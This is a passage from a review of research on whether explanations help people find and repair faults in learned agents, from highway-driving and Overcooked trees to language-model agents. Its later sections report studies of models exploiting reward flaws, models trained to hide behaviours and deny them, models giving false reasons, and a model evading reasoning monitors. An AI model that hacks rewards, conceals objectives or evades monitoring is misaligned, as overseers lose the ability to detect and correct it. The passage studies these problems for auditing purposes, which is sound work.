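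The same expectation could also make people see faults that aren't there, and most of these studies could not have detected that. Olson's participants did see a sound agent, but they knew that one of the two agents was faulty. Only the capture-the-flag experiments mixed sound and unsound cases without telling participants which were which, so their low scores come from the task closest to a real review.

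No participant in these studies had to find an unnamed fault in a policy tree like the highway car's. The cart-pole study came closest, but its question named the possible fault.

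## Does finding a fault lead to its correction?

Few researchers have asked people to correct an agent as well as find its fault. People have corrected agents when they had both an explanation and a tool for making changes. In the one experiment that compared seeing an agent's tree with not seeing it, the tree alone made no measurable difference. The researchers who built the methods made many of the other published repairs themselves.

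### What the car should have done instead

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) scored finding a fault and correcting it separately. Its method explains a crash in the highway-env driving simulator by looking for other actions that would have prevented it. It runs many altered versions of the five decisions before the crash and keeps those in which the car doesn't crash. Among these, it favours versions that change few actions, change them late, and still work when the other cars behave differently. It found at least one safe alternative for 89 per cent of a trained agent's 247 crashes.

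Sixty people recruited online studied ten crashes with explanations. Half of them learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead. The other half learned only which action to change. Everyone then looked at nine new crashes without an explanation, picked the action to change and gave an alternative.

| | Explanation included the alternative | Explanation left it out |
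|---|---|---|
| Picked the right action to change | 42.6% | 42.2% |
| Gave the right alternative | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The two groups differed by one answer out of 270 on identifying the faulty action, and by four on giving the right alternative. Both were much better at finding the faulty action than at correcting it. Even if everyone who gave the right alternative had also identified the faulty action, only about four in ten correct identifications would have led to a correction. The car has four other actions at each step, so a random guess at the alternative would be right 25 per cent of the time.

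People who had the fuller explanation were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, and they rated the explanation as more useful, more detailed and easier to act on. But they were no more accurate, which makes their added confidence a problem in a reviewer.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind helped at all. The test was also hard, because each of the nine crashes had only one solution and people could no longer see the explanations when they needed them. A reviewer who had the explanation for a given crash could have found the answer in it. The low scores therefore suggest that people didn't learn a general lesson from ten examples. Even that may not apply to explanations in the form of trees, since the ones tested were sequences of actions.

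A correct answer would not have repaired the agent either, because it would have prevented the failure in one episode without changing the policy. For the highway car's crash at second 30, a method that prefers few and late changes might recommend slowing down at second 29. That would have prevented the crash, but a developer who turned it into a rule would have a car that follows one metre behind the car in front and brakes at the last moment. The preference for alternatives that still work when other cars behave differently favours braking earlier.

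### Editing the tree of a fellow cook

In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) let people change the agent itself. Fifty people each teamed up with an agent in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soups. In one kitchen, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to pass each other what they need. In the other, which is open, they can work separately, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more, and sharing ingredients makes those soups easier to cook.

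The agent acted directly from a decision tree. The tree's tests were yes-or-no questions about details such as what each cook was holding, and its leaves held probabilities for whole tasks such as "get an onion". The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves, because large trees learned better, and then removed every branch the agent could never reach. This left two leaves for the barrier kitchen and three for the open one, without changing what the agent did. They used hard tests throughout training, so the readable tree was not an approximation of a soft one.

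Each participant belonged to one of five groups of ten and played four rounds in each kitchen:

- **Editing.** After each round, participants saw the tree and could change its tests, its actions and their probabilities. They could expand the tree to a maximum of 16 leaves and take as long as they liked.
- **Retraining.** The agent retrained itself for five minutes on how the participant had played, and the participant then saw the resulting tree.
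- **Seeing.** Participants saw the tree but couldn't change it.
- **Not seeing.** Participants played with the same agent and never saw its tree.
- **Network.** Participants played with a neural network that the researchers had trained with many different partners.

The researchers told participants to aim for their best score in the last round. These are the comparisons for that round:

| Comparison | Barrier kitchen | Open kitchen |
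|---|---|---|
| Seeing and not seeing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Editing and seeing | No significant difference | Editing better |
| Editing and not seeing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Network and editing | Network better | No significant difference |
| Network and seeing | Network better | Network better |

The researchers drew similar conclusions from each participant's best score over the four rounds. Seeing the tree brought no measurable benefit. Editing helped in one kitchen, but in the last round the editors did significantly better only than people who had seen the tree and couldn't edit it. If editing makes a real difference, the editors should also do better than people who never saw the tree.

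Small groups may explain this. With ten people in each, a simple comparison would detect a difference of one standard deviation only about 56 per cent of the time, and less often after correction for multiple comparisons, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit of seeing the tree. The trees were also so small that an attentive player could probably work out the policy within a round or two. Seeing a tree with eight or ten leaves might help a reviewer much more, since watching the agent would reveal less of its policy.

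Some people seem to have edited well. In the open kitchen, the editing and retraining groups' scores rose significantly between the first and last rounds, but the other three groups' scores didn't. In the barrier kitchen, no group improved significantly, but in the last two rounds several editors beat the highest score that anyone had reached with the network. People who already knew decision trees scored higher in the open kitchen's last round. Participants' usability ratings for the editor averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and ranged from good to very poor.

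The network also started with an advantage. Paired with a simulated partner, it averaged 403 points in the barrier kitchen and 295 in the open one, while the tree averaged 315 and 171. The editors therefore had to close that gap before they could get ahead. Developers may face the same choice between a strong agent that nobody can read and a weaker one that people can improve. Neither option was very good here. Two simple hand-written cooks that share ingredients score 408 in the open kitchen, and none of the five groups came near that.

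Paleja and colleagues did not plant a fault in the agent, so a rising score doesn't prove that anyone found one and removed it. A participant could have improved the agent by trying a few changes and keeping whichever worked.

### An explanation that is also the control panel

The best evidence that explanation and correction work well together comes from a program that sorts messages. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built an email-like program called EluciDebug that decides from the words in a message whether it is about hockey or baseball. It estimates how typical a word $w$ is of a topic $c$ as

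$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{w,c} + F_{w,c}}{\sum_x \left(p_{x,c} + F_{x,c}\right)}$$

where $F_{w,c}$ is how often the word appears in the messages already sorted under that topic, and $p_{w,c}$ is a starting count, normally 1. The sum runs over all the words that the program uses.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which appear 40 times in total in the hockey messages and 40 times in total in the baseball messages. "Stanley" (from the Stanley Cup, a hockey trophy) appears three times under hockey and never under baseball. Its probability is (1 + 3)/(10 + 40) = 0.08 for hockey and 1/50 = 0.02 for baseball, so each "Stanley" in a new message multiplies the odds of hockey over baseball by four.

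EluciDebug shows this as a pair of bars for each word. A user who thinks "Stanley" should count for more can drag the hockey bar upwards, which raises the starting count. At a count of 6, the hockey probability becomes (6 + 3)/(15 + 40), or about 0.16, and the word now makes hockey about eight times as likely. Users can also add words, delete them and undo any change. They make corrections where they read the explanation, so they don't have to work out how to turn their understanding into a change.

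The researchers gave 77 people with little or no programming experience half an hour to make the program as accurate as possible. The program started with only ten sorted messages and nearly 1,200 unsorted ones. Forty people had the explanations and could edit the words or label messages with the right topic. The other 37 could only label messages. The table gives accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program puts the wrong messages in a folder or misses ones that belong there.

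| | Explanations and word editing | Labelling only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled per person | 47 | 182 |
| Test of understanding (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| Accuracy of the finished program (F1) | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy if it used every word (F1) | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People with the explanations ended up with better programs than people who only labelled messages. They labelled far fewer messages, and each of their actions improved the program about twice as much. But the program normally used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues later rebuilt everyone's program to use every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled had the better programs, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples.

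If more training is easy to run, it may improve an agent that lacks skill more than a reviewer's careful edits would. More training won't help when the reward is at fault.

The gain in understanding is probably smaller than the scores suggest. During the test, the explanation group could see a list of important words like the one in the program, and the other group could not. About three-quarters of the difference between the groups came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, where such a list helps most. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8).

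People who understood the program better also tended to have a more accurate program, but the correlation was weak (0.28). It was also calculated across both groups together, and one group scored higher on both measures, so a correlation could appear even if understanding made no difference to anyone's corrections.

Kulesza and colleagues predict that explanations will frustrate people who can see what is wrong but have no way to correct it. The cooks who saw a tree they couldn't edit were in roughly that position.

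### Thirteen people repair Mario

Only one of these experiments had people from outside the research team repair a learned agent's known failures. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, trained an agent on the first level of a copy of the video game Super Mario Bros. They then built a new level in which it failed in three places:

- It ran into enemies when there were coins above it.
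- It tried to jump on enemies, hit a platform overhead and died.
- It jumped in circles for ever in front of a trapped enemy.

Thirteen students and staff members had to get Mario through this level. None of them was an expert in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. They repaired the agent in four steps:

1. The participant pauses the game where things start to go wrong and asks why Mario took an action, or why he didn't take another one.
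2. The software answers with a template that gives the two facts that mattered most, how safe the action is and what Mario is trying to achieve. For a "why didn't" question, it adds what would have to be different for Mario to take the other action.
3. The participant corrects the answer with drop-down menus, choosing the facts that should matter, a better action and a goal such as "kill an enemy".
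4. Mario practises in a small training area that matches the chosen facts. He begins with the suggested action, then mixes his old policy with random moves, and earns reward only for the chosen goal. After three successes, the software copies the new behaviour into the policy wherever the same facts apply.

A patch like this takes between 5 and 30 seconds to compute, so people could watch the result and try again. Twelve of the thirteen participants got Mario through the level, and the other couldn't stop him from jumping in circles. The three repairs took about 25 minutes on average, and eight people said they had made every change they wanted, including changes to suit their own taste.

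The researchers also tried to remove the bugs in the usual way, by changing the reward and retraining. They made eight new versions of Mario, which took three to seven hours to train. Two versions still had all three bugs, and the other six still ran into enemies under coins. So thirteen non-experts did better with the patching tool than its designers did with reward changes. This result is impressive, but it compares the tools as much as the people.

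Participants didn't have to search for these failures, because Mario visibly died or got stuck and they knew they had to get him past three trouble spots. They also didn't have to find the cause. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suspect that the agent ran into enemies under coins because it had learned an inaccurate picture of how the game works, and that a faulty reward caused the other two bugs. But they inferred this from which bugs the reward changes removed, and they say they still need a better way to understand what causes the bugs and how the patches fix them.

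The repairs may also be fragile. Two patches with conflicting goals can apply to similar situations and produce new unwanted behaviour, and it is hard to change the agent's overall style one patch at a time. The researchers report how Mario did on the level that people had repaired him for, but not on other levels, which a developer would also want to know.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from the explanations. All thirteen participants had both the explanations and the menus. Similarly, people in the message-sorting experiment had either both explanations and word editing or neither. A group with the same menus but no answers to their questions might have repaired Mario almost as often. When the researchers asked which parts were most useful, most people named the menus for choosing an action and a goal, and only one mentioned an answer to a "why did" question. But nine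 of the thirteen preferred to ask only "why didn't" questions. The most popular part of those answers was what would have to change for Mario to do what they wanted, which the menus alone don't show.

For the highway car, it would be easy to write a patch that slows the car down when the car ahead is close and the left lane is not free. But the participant would also need to choose a goal from the menu, and "keep your distance" wouldn't be there if the designers never thought of following distance. Some of the thirteen participants had this problem with Mario and couldn't describe the change they wanted in the terms the software offered.

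### Rules that nobody has to read

Tappler and colleagues used rules to improve agents without asking reviewers to read the rules. For example, a Pac-Man network had a rule against walking north into a wall. Their system, LEGIBLE, extended this rule to the other three directions, and the reward rose when LEGIBLE enforced the extended rule.

To find such rules, LEGIBLE collects the situations in which the network chose an action and those in which it rated that action worst. A standard algorithm then looks for conditions that separate these situations from the others, favouring inputs that strongly influenced the network's choices. LEGIBLE keeps a rule only if it is right at least 90 per cent of the time and applies in at least 1 per cent of situations.

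If exactly one "do this" rule applies during play, the agent follows it instead of the network. Otherwise, LEGIBLE removes any action that a "don't do this" rule forbids, and the agent takes the remaining action that the network rates highest.

When Pac-Man walks into a wall, he stays where he is and loses a point. The networks had partly learned this for the other directions too, but they avoided some walls only when extra conditions were met. The simpler rule covers all the walls. A person who read it would see at once what the agent had failed to generalise, and would readily agree that it should.

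Across six Pac-Man levels, the best combinations of rules raised the average reward by 20 to 52 per cent. Training the networks for twice as long changed it by at most about 6 per cent, and sometimes lowered it. When tested one at a time, 8 to 16 per cent of the extended rule sets brought a significant improvement, compared with at most 4 per cent of the random sets. A few useless sets can be expected to pass such a test by chance, so the random rules probably did little or nothing for Pac-Man. In several driving tasks, the random rules had done better than the extended ones, which suggests that rotating a maze by 90 degrees is a better symmetry than those the researchers wrote for traffic.

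In LEGIBLE, people supply the symmetries and a program does the rest. The paper therefore shows that rules can work well for repairing an agent, but it gives no evidence on whether a person who read the rules would understand the agent or know which rules to enforce.

Tappler and colleagues did once use rules to explain a failure they had noticed by watching the agents play. Some Pac-Man agents, trained with a different algorithm, chased ghosts so recklessly that they often died. Ghosts are safe to eat only for a short time after Pac-Man swallows a capsule. In the small level, the rules for the reckless agents mentioned ghosts about as often as the rules for more careful agents did (78 against 82 per cent), but mentioned whether a ghost was safe to eat much less often (21 against 60 per cent). This is a plausible explanation of the failure, and a reader could understand it quickly.

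The researchers found the fault but didn't repair it, even though they knew more about these agents than an outside reviewer would and had an explanation that made sense. They note that enforcing rules does not work well on agents trained with this algorithm, and they don't report trying anything else.

### Repairs by the people who built the method

Delfosse and colleagues were able to correct the Pong agent that tracked its opponent's paddle, partly because they had designed it for correction. Their agents, called SCoBots, first list the objects on the screen with their properties, such as position and colour. From these they calculate relations, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action. A developer can delete an object, a property, a relation or an action and retrain the agent without it.

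In Pong, the researchers could therefore delete exactly what had misled the agent, without writing a better policy or guessing at a new reward.

This works when an agent uses something it should ignore. The highway car has the opposite problem, since its inputs are fine and it lacks a reason to brake. For such cases, developers can use the same named quantities to add a term to the reward:

$$R_{\text{expert}} = \sum_g \alpha_g \, g$$

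Each $g$ is a quantity the agent already calculates, such as its distance from the ball, and $\alpha_g$ is a weight the developer chooses, negative for a penalty. For the highway car, $g$ could be the number of metres by which the gap falls short of the safe distance. With similar guidance, Delfosse and colleagues also corrected an agent for Kangaroo, another Atari game, so that in every test it completed the level as the designers intended. The developer still has to choose a weight that doesn't give the agent a smaller total penalty for crashing.

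Kohler and colleagues offer a more direct way to make changes. Their method, INTERPRETER, copies a network into a tree and then writes the tree as a short Python program, merging any branches that turn out to be redundant. The highway car's tree would look something like this:

```
if gap >= 20:
    speed_up()
elif left_lane_free:
    move_left()
else:
    keep_speed()
```

A programmer can replace the last line with `slow_down()`, raise the value from 20 to 45 and rerun the simulator within minutes. Kohler and colleagues report that edits to such programs corrected misaligned behaviour in Atari games. This is good evidence that an edit can work once someone knows what to change, but it doesn't show how often a reviewer would think of the right edit.

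Participants in the highway experiment, few of whom had a computing background, found the if–else program the hardest format to use. Developers might well find it easier, but a company that wants driving instructors to review its cars should probably not give them explanations written in Python.

In Pong and Kangaroo, the people who made the repair had also designed the method. The same is true of the simplified Pong game, where the researchers who verified the tree wrote the extra test that stopped the tree from losing. People in this position know the reward and the training code, and they can run any altered version of the game. They also choose which repairs to publish, so a method that fixed only one fault in six could look excellent in a paper that described only that one.

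Outside reviewers have fewer recorded successes. They have got Mario through a level, improved a message sorter and raised a cooking agent's scores in one of two kitchens. None of these experiments required them to find a fault in a policy tree that nobody had pointed out to them, edit the tree and check that the failure had gone. EvalXRL, a benchmark proposed by Rachum and colleagues, would test every method on the same planted faults, which would make selective reporting harder, but an AI coder would make the repairs instead of a human reviewer.

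## Does the evidence carry over to agents built on language models?

Nearly every tree that people read in these experiments described a very small agent. The highway car chooses among five actions, the cooking agent's trees had two or three leaves, and the tree that Tambwekar and Gombolay showed had eight. Many agents that companies now use are built on large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. Such an agent reads a request, then writes commands and reads what the computer returns until it stops. Nobody can read its policy as a tree, so reviewers rely on other explanations. Researchers have often tested these explanations on AI investigators instead of people.

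### Why a small tree won't do

A policy tree needs at least one leaf for every action the agent might take. If a language model writes a command as 20 fragments of text and picks each fragment from 100,000 options, it can write 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different commands. Most are gibberish, but a tree with a leaf for each sensible command would still be far too large for anyone to read.

The tests in the tree are a problem too. The highway car's tree uses tests for a gap in metres and a free lane, which the simulator supplies as named inputs. A language model's input is all the text so far, including the request, the files it has opened and any error messages. Someone would have to choose which facts in that text to turn into named inputs. The tree couldn't include any fact they left out, as with the oxygen level in Seaquest.

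A small decision tree could describe one narrow habit, such as whether a coding agent runs the tests before it submits its work. That might help a reviewer who already suspects this habit, but it would not help validate the agent as a whole.

The runs are also long. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated by hand 1,794 runs in which seven language models worked at a computer's command line. These runs contained over 63,000 steps, or about 35 each. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. The highway car's crash develops similarly, but the car's reviewer can look up the bad leaf.

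### What reviewers read instead

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is the closest a reviewer gets to asking the agent why it did something. When there are too many transcripts to read, a second language model can summarise them. Reviewers may also get reports from auditing tools that question an agent, examine its neural network or search its records.

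*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that reads the logs of a training run and reports when a model began to exploit a flaw in its reward. The researchers planted the flaws themselves so that they could compare the agent's reports with a known answer. In one run, a model earned a bonus of 0.5 whenever it praised its own answer. Models learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight set-ups, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478 of training.

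A paragraph of reasoning explains one decision and makes no definite prediction about others, so researchers can't measure its fidelity the way they measure a surrogate tree's. But it can misrepresent the policy as badly as a tree can. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models can give fluent reasons that don't reflect the computation behind their answers.

### Putting one branch into words

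Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, combine trees with language models. In their method, the language model writes the explanation, while the agent it explains is still a small one:

1. Record the agent's behaviour and fit a surrogate tree to it, using the procedure that VIPER extends.
2. For the decision in question, follow the tree from top to leaf and keep only the tests along that path.
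3. Turn the path into text with a template and give it to a language model, together with a description of the task, a few examples and the agent's action.

For the highway car at second 11, the path is "closer than 20 metres, left lane not free, keep speed". A language model might write that the car keeps its speed because another car is close ahead and the left lane isn't free. It might add that the car is waiting for a chance to overtake, which the path doesn't support.

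The researchers tested their method on a simulated rescue team that searches 20 rooms for victims, some of them under rubble. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, others explored every room first, and others walked a fixed route and ignored both rubble and victims. An expert checked small samples of explanations by GPT-4 to see whether they identified the agent's strategy:

| Agent | GPT-4 had the path | GPT-4 had sample moves | GPT-4 had neither |
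|---|---|---|---|
| Explores first (ambiguous situations) | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Walks a fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 assumed from the task that the agents were clearing rubble and rescuing people. It assumed this even of an agent that walked past victims, which is a serious failure. This should worry anyone who relies on a language model to explain failures.

GPT-4 also invented far fewer claims when it had the path. It sometimes invented more when given sample moves than when given no information about the agent's behaviour, apparently because it answered more cautiously without any information. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, could fit only five sample moves into the language model's input. Today's models accept much longer inputs, so the path's advantage over raw examples may have shrunk.

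Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people, mostly or entirely university students. Participants watched an agent move, predicted its next move, read an explanation, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. They did significantly better with the language model's account of the path than with no explanation or an account based on sample moves, and about as well as they did with a human expert's explanations.

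They also did better with the language model's account than with the template's version of the same path, so the wording mattered. The plain text in the highway experiment also came from a template, and people might have done better there with prose written by a language model.

However, participants couldn't tell which claims the language model had invented. The claims they marked as invented didn't correlate significantly with the ones that were, and the invented claims didn't significantly affect their predictions, so a prediction task would not have revealed the problem. In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they had still liked it at least as much as the better one because it could have been true of a different agent.

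The study did not ask anyone to find or repair a fault. The method also has the weaknesses of surrogates, since a language model will describe a misleading path through the tree as convincingly as an accurate one. Because the tree needs structured inputs, the method can't yet explain an agent that works from images, and free text poses a similar problem.

### Predicting a language model's answers

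*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of explanations for language models. An AI investigator, GPT-4, had to predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring. For each question, it saw ten similar ones with the model's answers, either alone or with explanations. The explanations were the model's own reasons, a similar question that had received a different answer, or a list of the most influential words, chosen by one of two methods.

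The main measure of error was

$$\text{error} = y \ln\frac{y}{p} + (1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-p}$$

where $y$ is the model's probability of answering "yes" and $p$ is GPT-4's prediction of it. A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 scores about 0.09. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09 to 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.10, so none of the four kinds reliably helped.

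GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and correctly described how the formula worked, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.30, and with the exact weights it fell to 0.16. The problem therefore seems to have been the explanations.

Ten people also made some of the predictions. No kind of explanation clearly helped them overall, though the reasons the model gave and the word lists helped with the hiring questions. Both language models are very small by today's standards, and newer models may give better explanations of their own behaviour.

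### Searching for hidden behaviour

Reviewers often have to find behaviour that nobody has described to them. In an auditing game, researchers train a hidden behaviour into a model, and investigators who don't know what it is try to identify it. Marks and colleagues held one in 2025 with teams of people as the investigators. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward. This shows that people can succeed at such a task, but four teams are too few to show which tools helped them succeed.

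People can't play again once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into 56 models, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, and also trained the models not to admit to them. Haiku could chat with each model and in most conditions had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. These are some of the results:

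| What the AI investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 earlier conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers from a version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a helper AI that wrote many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Of these, the summaries are closest to what a human reviewer would get, and they changed which behaviours Haiku found. With summaries, Haiku identified the models that agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But it identified the models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts with summaries, compared with 60 without. Haiku questioned the models about a third as often after reading summaries, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to follow up ideas from the summaries.

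The researchers also scored each tool on its own. They either asked a language model for ten guesses at the hidden behaviour based on the tool's output, or checked whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence of it. Tools that did well on these tests did not always help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Distraction is one cause, as with the summaries. Another is that Haiku neglected some tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where Haiku could choose a text for the model to continue, it never did so. It also misinterpreted good evidence. One model became increasingly peppy as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but Haiku took it for flattery. Rachum and colleagues plan to use an AI in place of a human repairer, and they regard the gap as a direct warning about their own benchmark.

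How much the tools helped also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. For the hardest group of models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### A small tree inside a language model

Zhong and colleagues trained language models to follow decision trees, which is the closest this research comes to the experiments on trees. Each of their 720 small models read ten facts about a situation, such as the level of oversight and the estimated risk, and answered yes or no according to a hidden tree. The researchers used trees so that they would know the right answer, and they don't claim that language models normally store their policies this way.

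The investigator was again an AI. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's answers and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to 90 new cases. The researchers had trained some models to give the true reasons for their answers, some to give false reasons based on irrelevant facts, and some to give no reasons.

| Model's training | Correct predictions without its reasons | Correct predictions with its reasons |
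|---|---|---|
| True reasons | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| No reasons | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| False reasons | 75.0% | 73.1% |

True reasons helped considerably. The small loss from false reasons could be due to chance, but the investigator's rules mentioned the irrelevant facts more often than chance would explain. A reviewer of a real agent doesn't know whether the reasons it gives are true or false.

When the models gave no reasons, the size of the tree mattered most. From the ten answers alone, the investigator correctly predicted 94 per cent of new answers for trees with two leaves but only 57 per cent for trees with sixteen, and no tool raised the figure for sixteen leaves above 61 per cent. One reason is that ten examples can't cover sixteen leaves. If all the leaves are equally likely, ten random cases miss an average of 16 × (15/16)¹⁰, or about eight, whereas a person who could read the tree would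 see them all. Someone who reads ten transcripts of a language-model agent also sees only some of its behaviour, and the agent can meet far more than sixteen kinds of situation.

Most tools that examined the models' networks made no reliable difference. The exceptions measured how strongly each fact affected the answer, and they added 3 to 5 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

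$$0 \le A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

$A$ is the accuracy of an ideal investigator with or without the tool's output. $I$ is the information the output contains about the model's answer beyond what the examples and the model's reasons provide. The gain in accuracy can't be negative, because an ideal investigator would ignore useless output. By the same reasoning, Haiku's lower success rate with summaries must have come from how it used them.

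### People reading transcripts

Few experiments appear to have compared how people review agents' transcripts with and without explanations. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 real coding sessions, notes that earlier studies mainly examined how agents fail on prepared tasks or what happened to their code, and did not examine how developers correct an agent as it works.

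Joshi (2026) ran such an experiment in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, with ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs. Each participant reviewed three failed runs of a coding agent: one with only the transcript, one with an added explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and one with a structured report. The report contained a diagram of the run, an account of the cause and suggested fixes. Two experts rated the fixes that participants proposed.

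| | Transcript only | Chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: cause identified | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of fix (1–5) | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: cause identified | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of fix (1–5) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

These large differences suggest that help with a transcript can be useful. But the evidence is weak. Each person saw only one failure in each condition, and the report already contained a cause and suggested fixes, so participants could score well by copying. The experts noticed that the report's recommendations had shaped the proposals. The ratings also don't show whether any of the fixes would have worked when the agent ran again.

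An incorrect report would be a harder test of whether explanations help reviewers. The software that writes the reports put 26 of 32 failures in the right category, so some reports are likely to be wrong. Developers' average confidence was 6.1 out of 7 with the report and 3.2 with the transcript alone, and this higher confidence may make them less likely to notice an error.

### Penalising the written reasoning

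Training an agent not to write reasoning that reveals a fault could remove the evidence and leave the fault. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the safety report for Google's model of that name, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says that the model's reasoning is readable by default. He adds that the model can often evade people or programs that monitor this reasoning when it has a motive to do so, although it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

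Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately did something similar with their models' answers to make the hidden behaviours harder to find. They trained the models on conversations from which another AI had removed the admissions, and added examples of the behaviour to preserve it. Afterwards the models admitted to the behaviour far less often, but still showed it more than the original model did. Because the researchers meant to preserve the behaviour, their results can't show how often such training would leave a fault in place by accident. But anyone who judged these models by their admissions would have thought the training had removed most of the problem. Editing a surrogate tree doesn't repair an agent either, but it doesn't train the agent to hide the fault.
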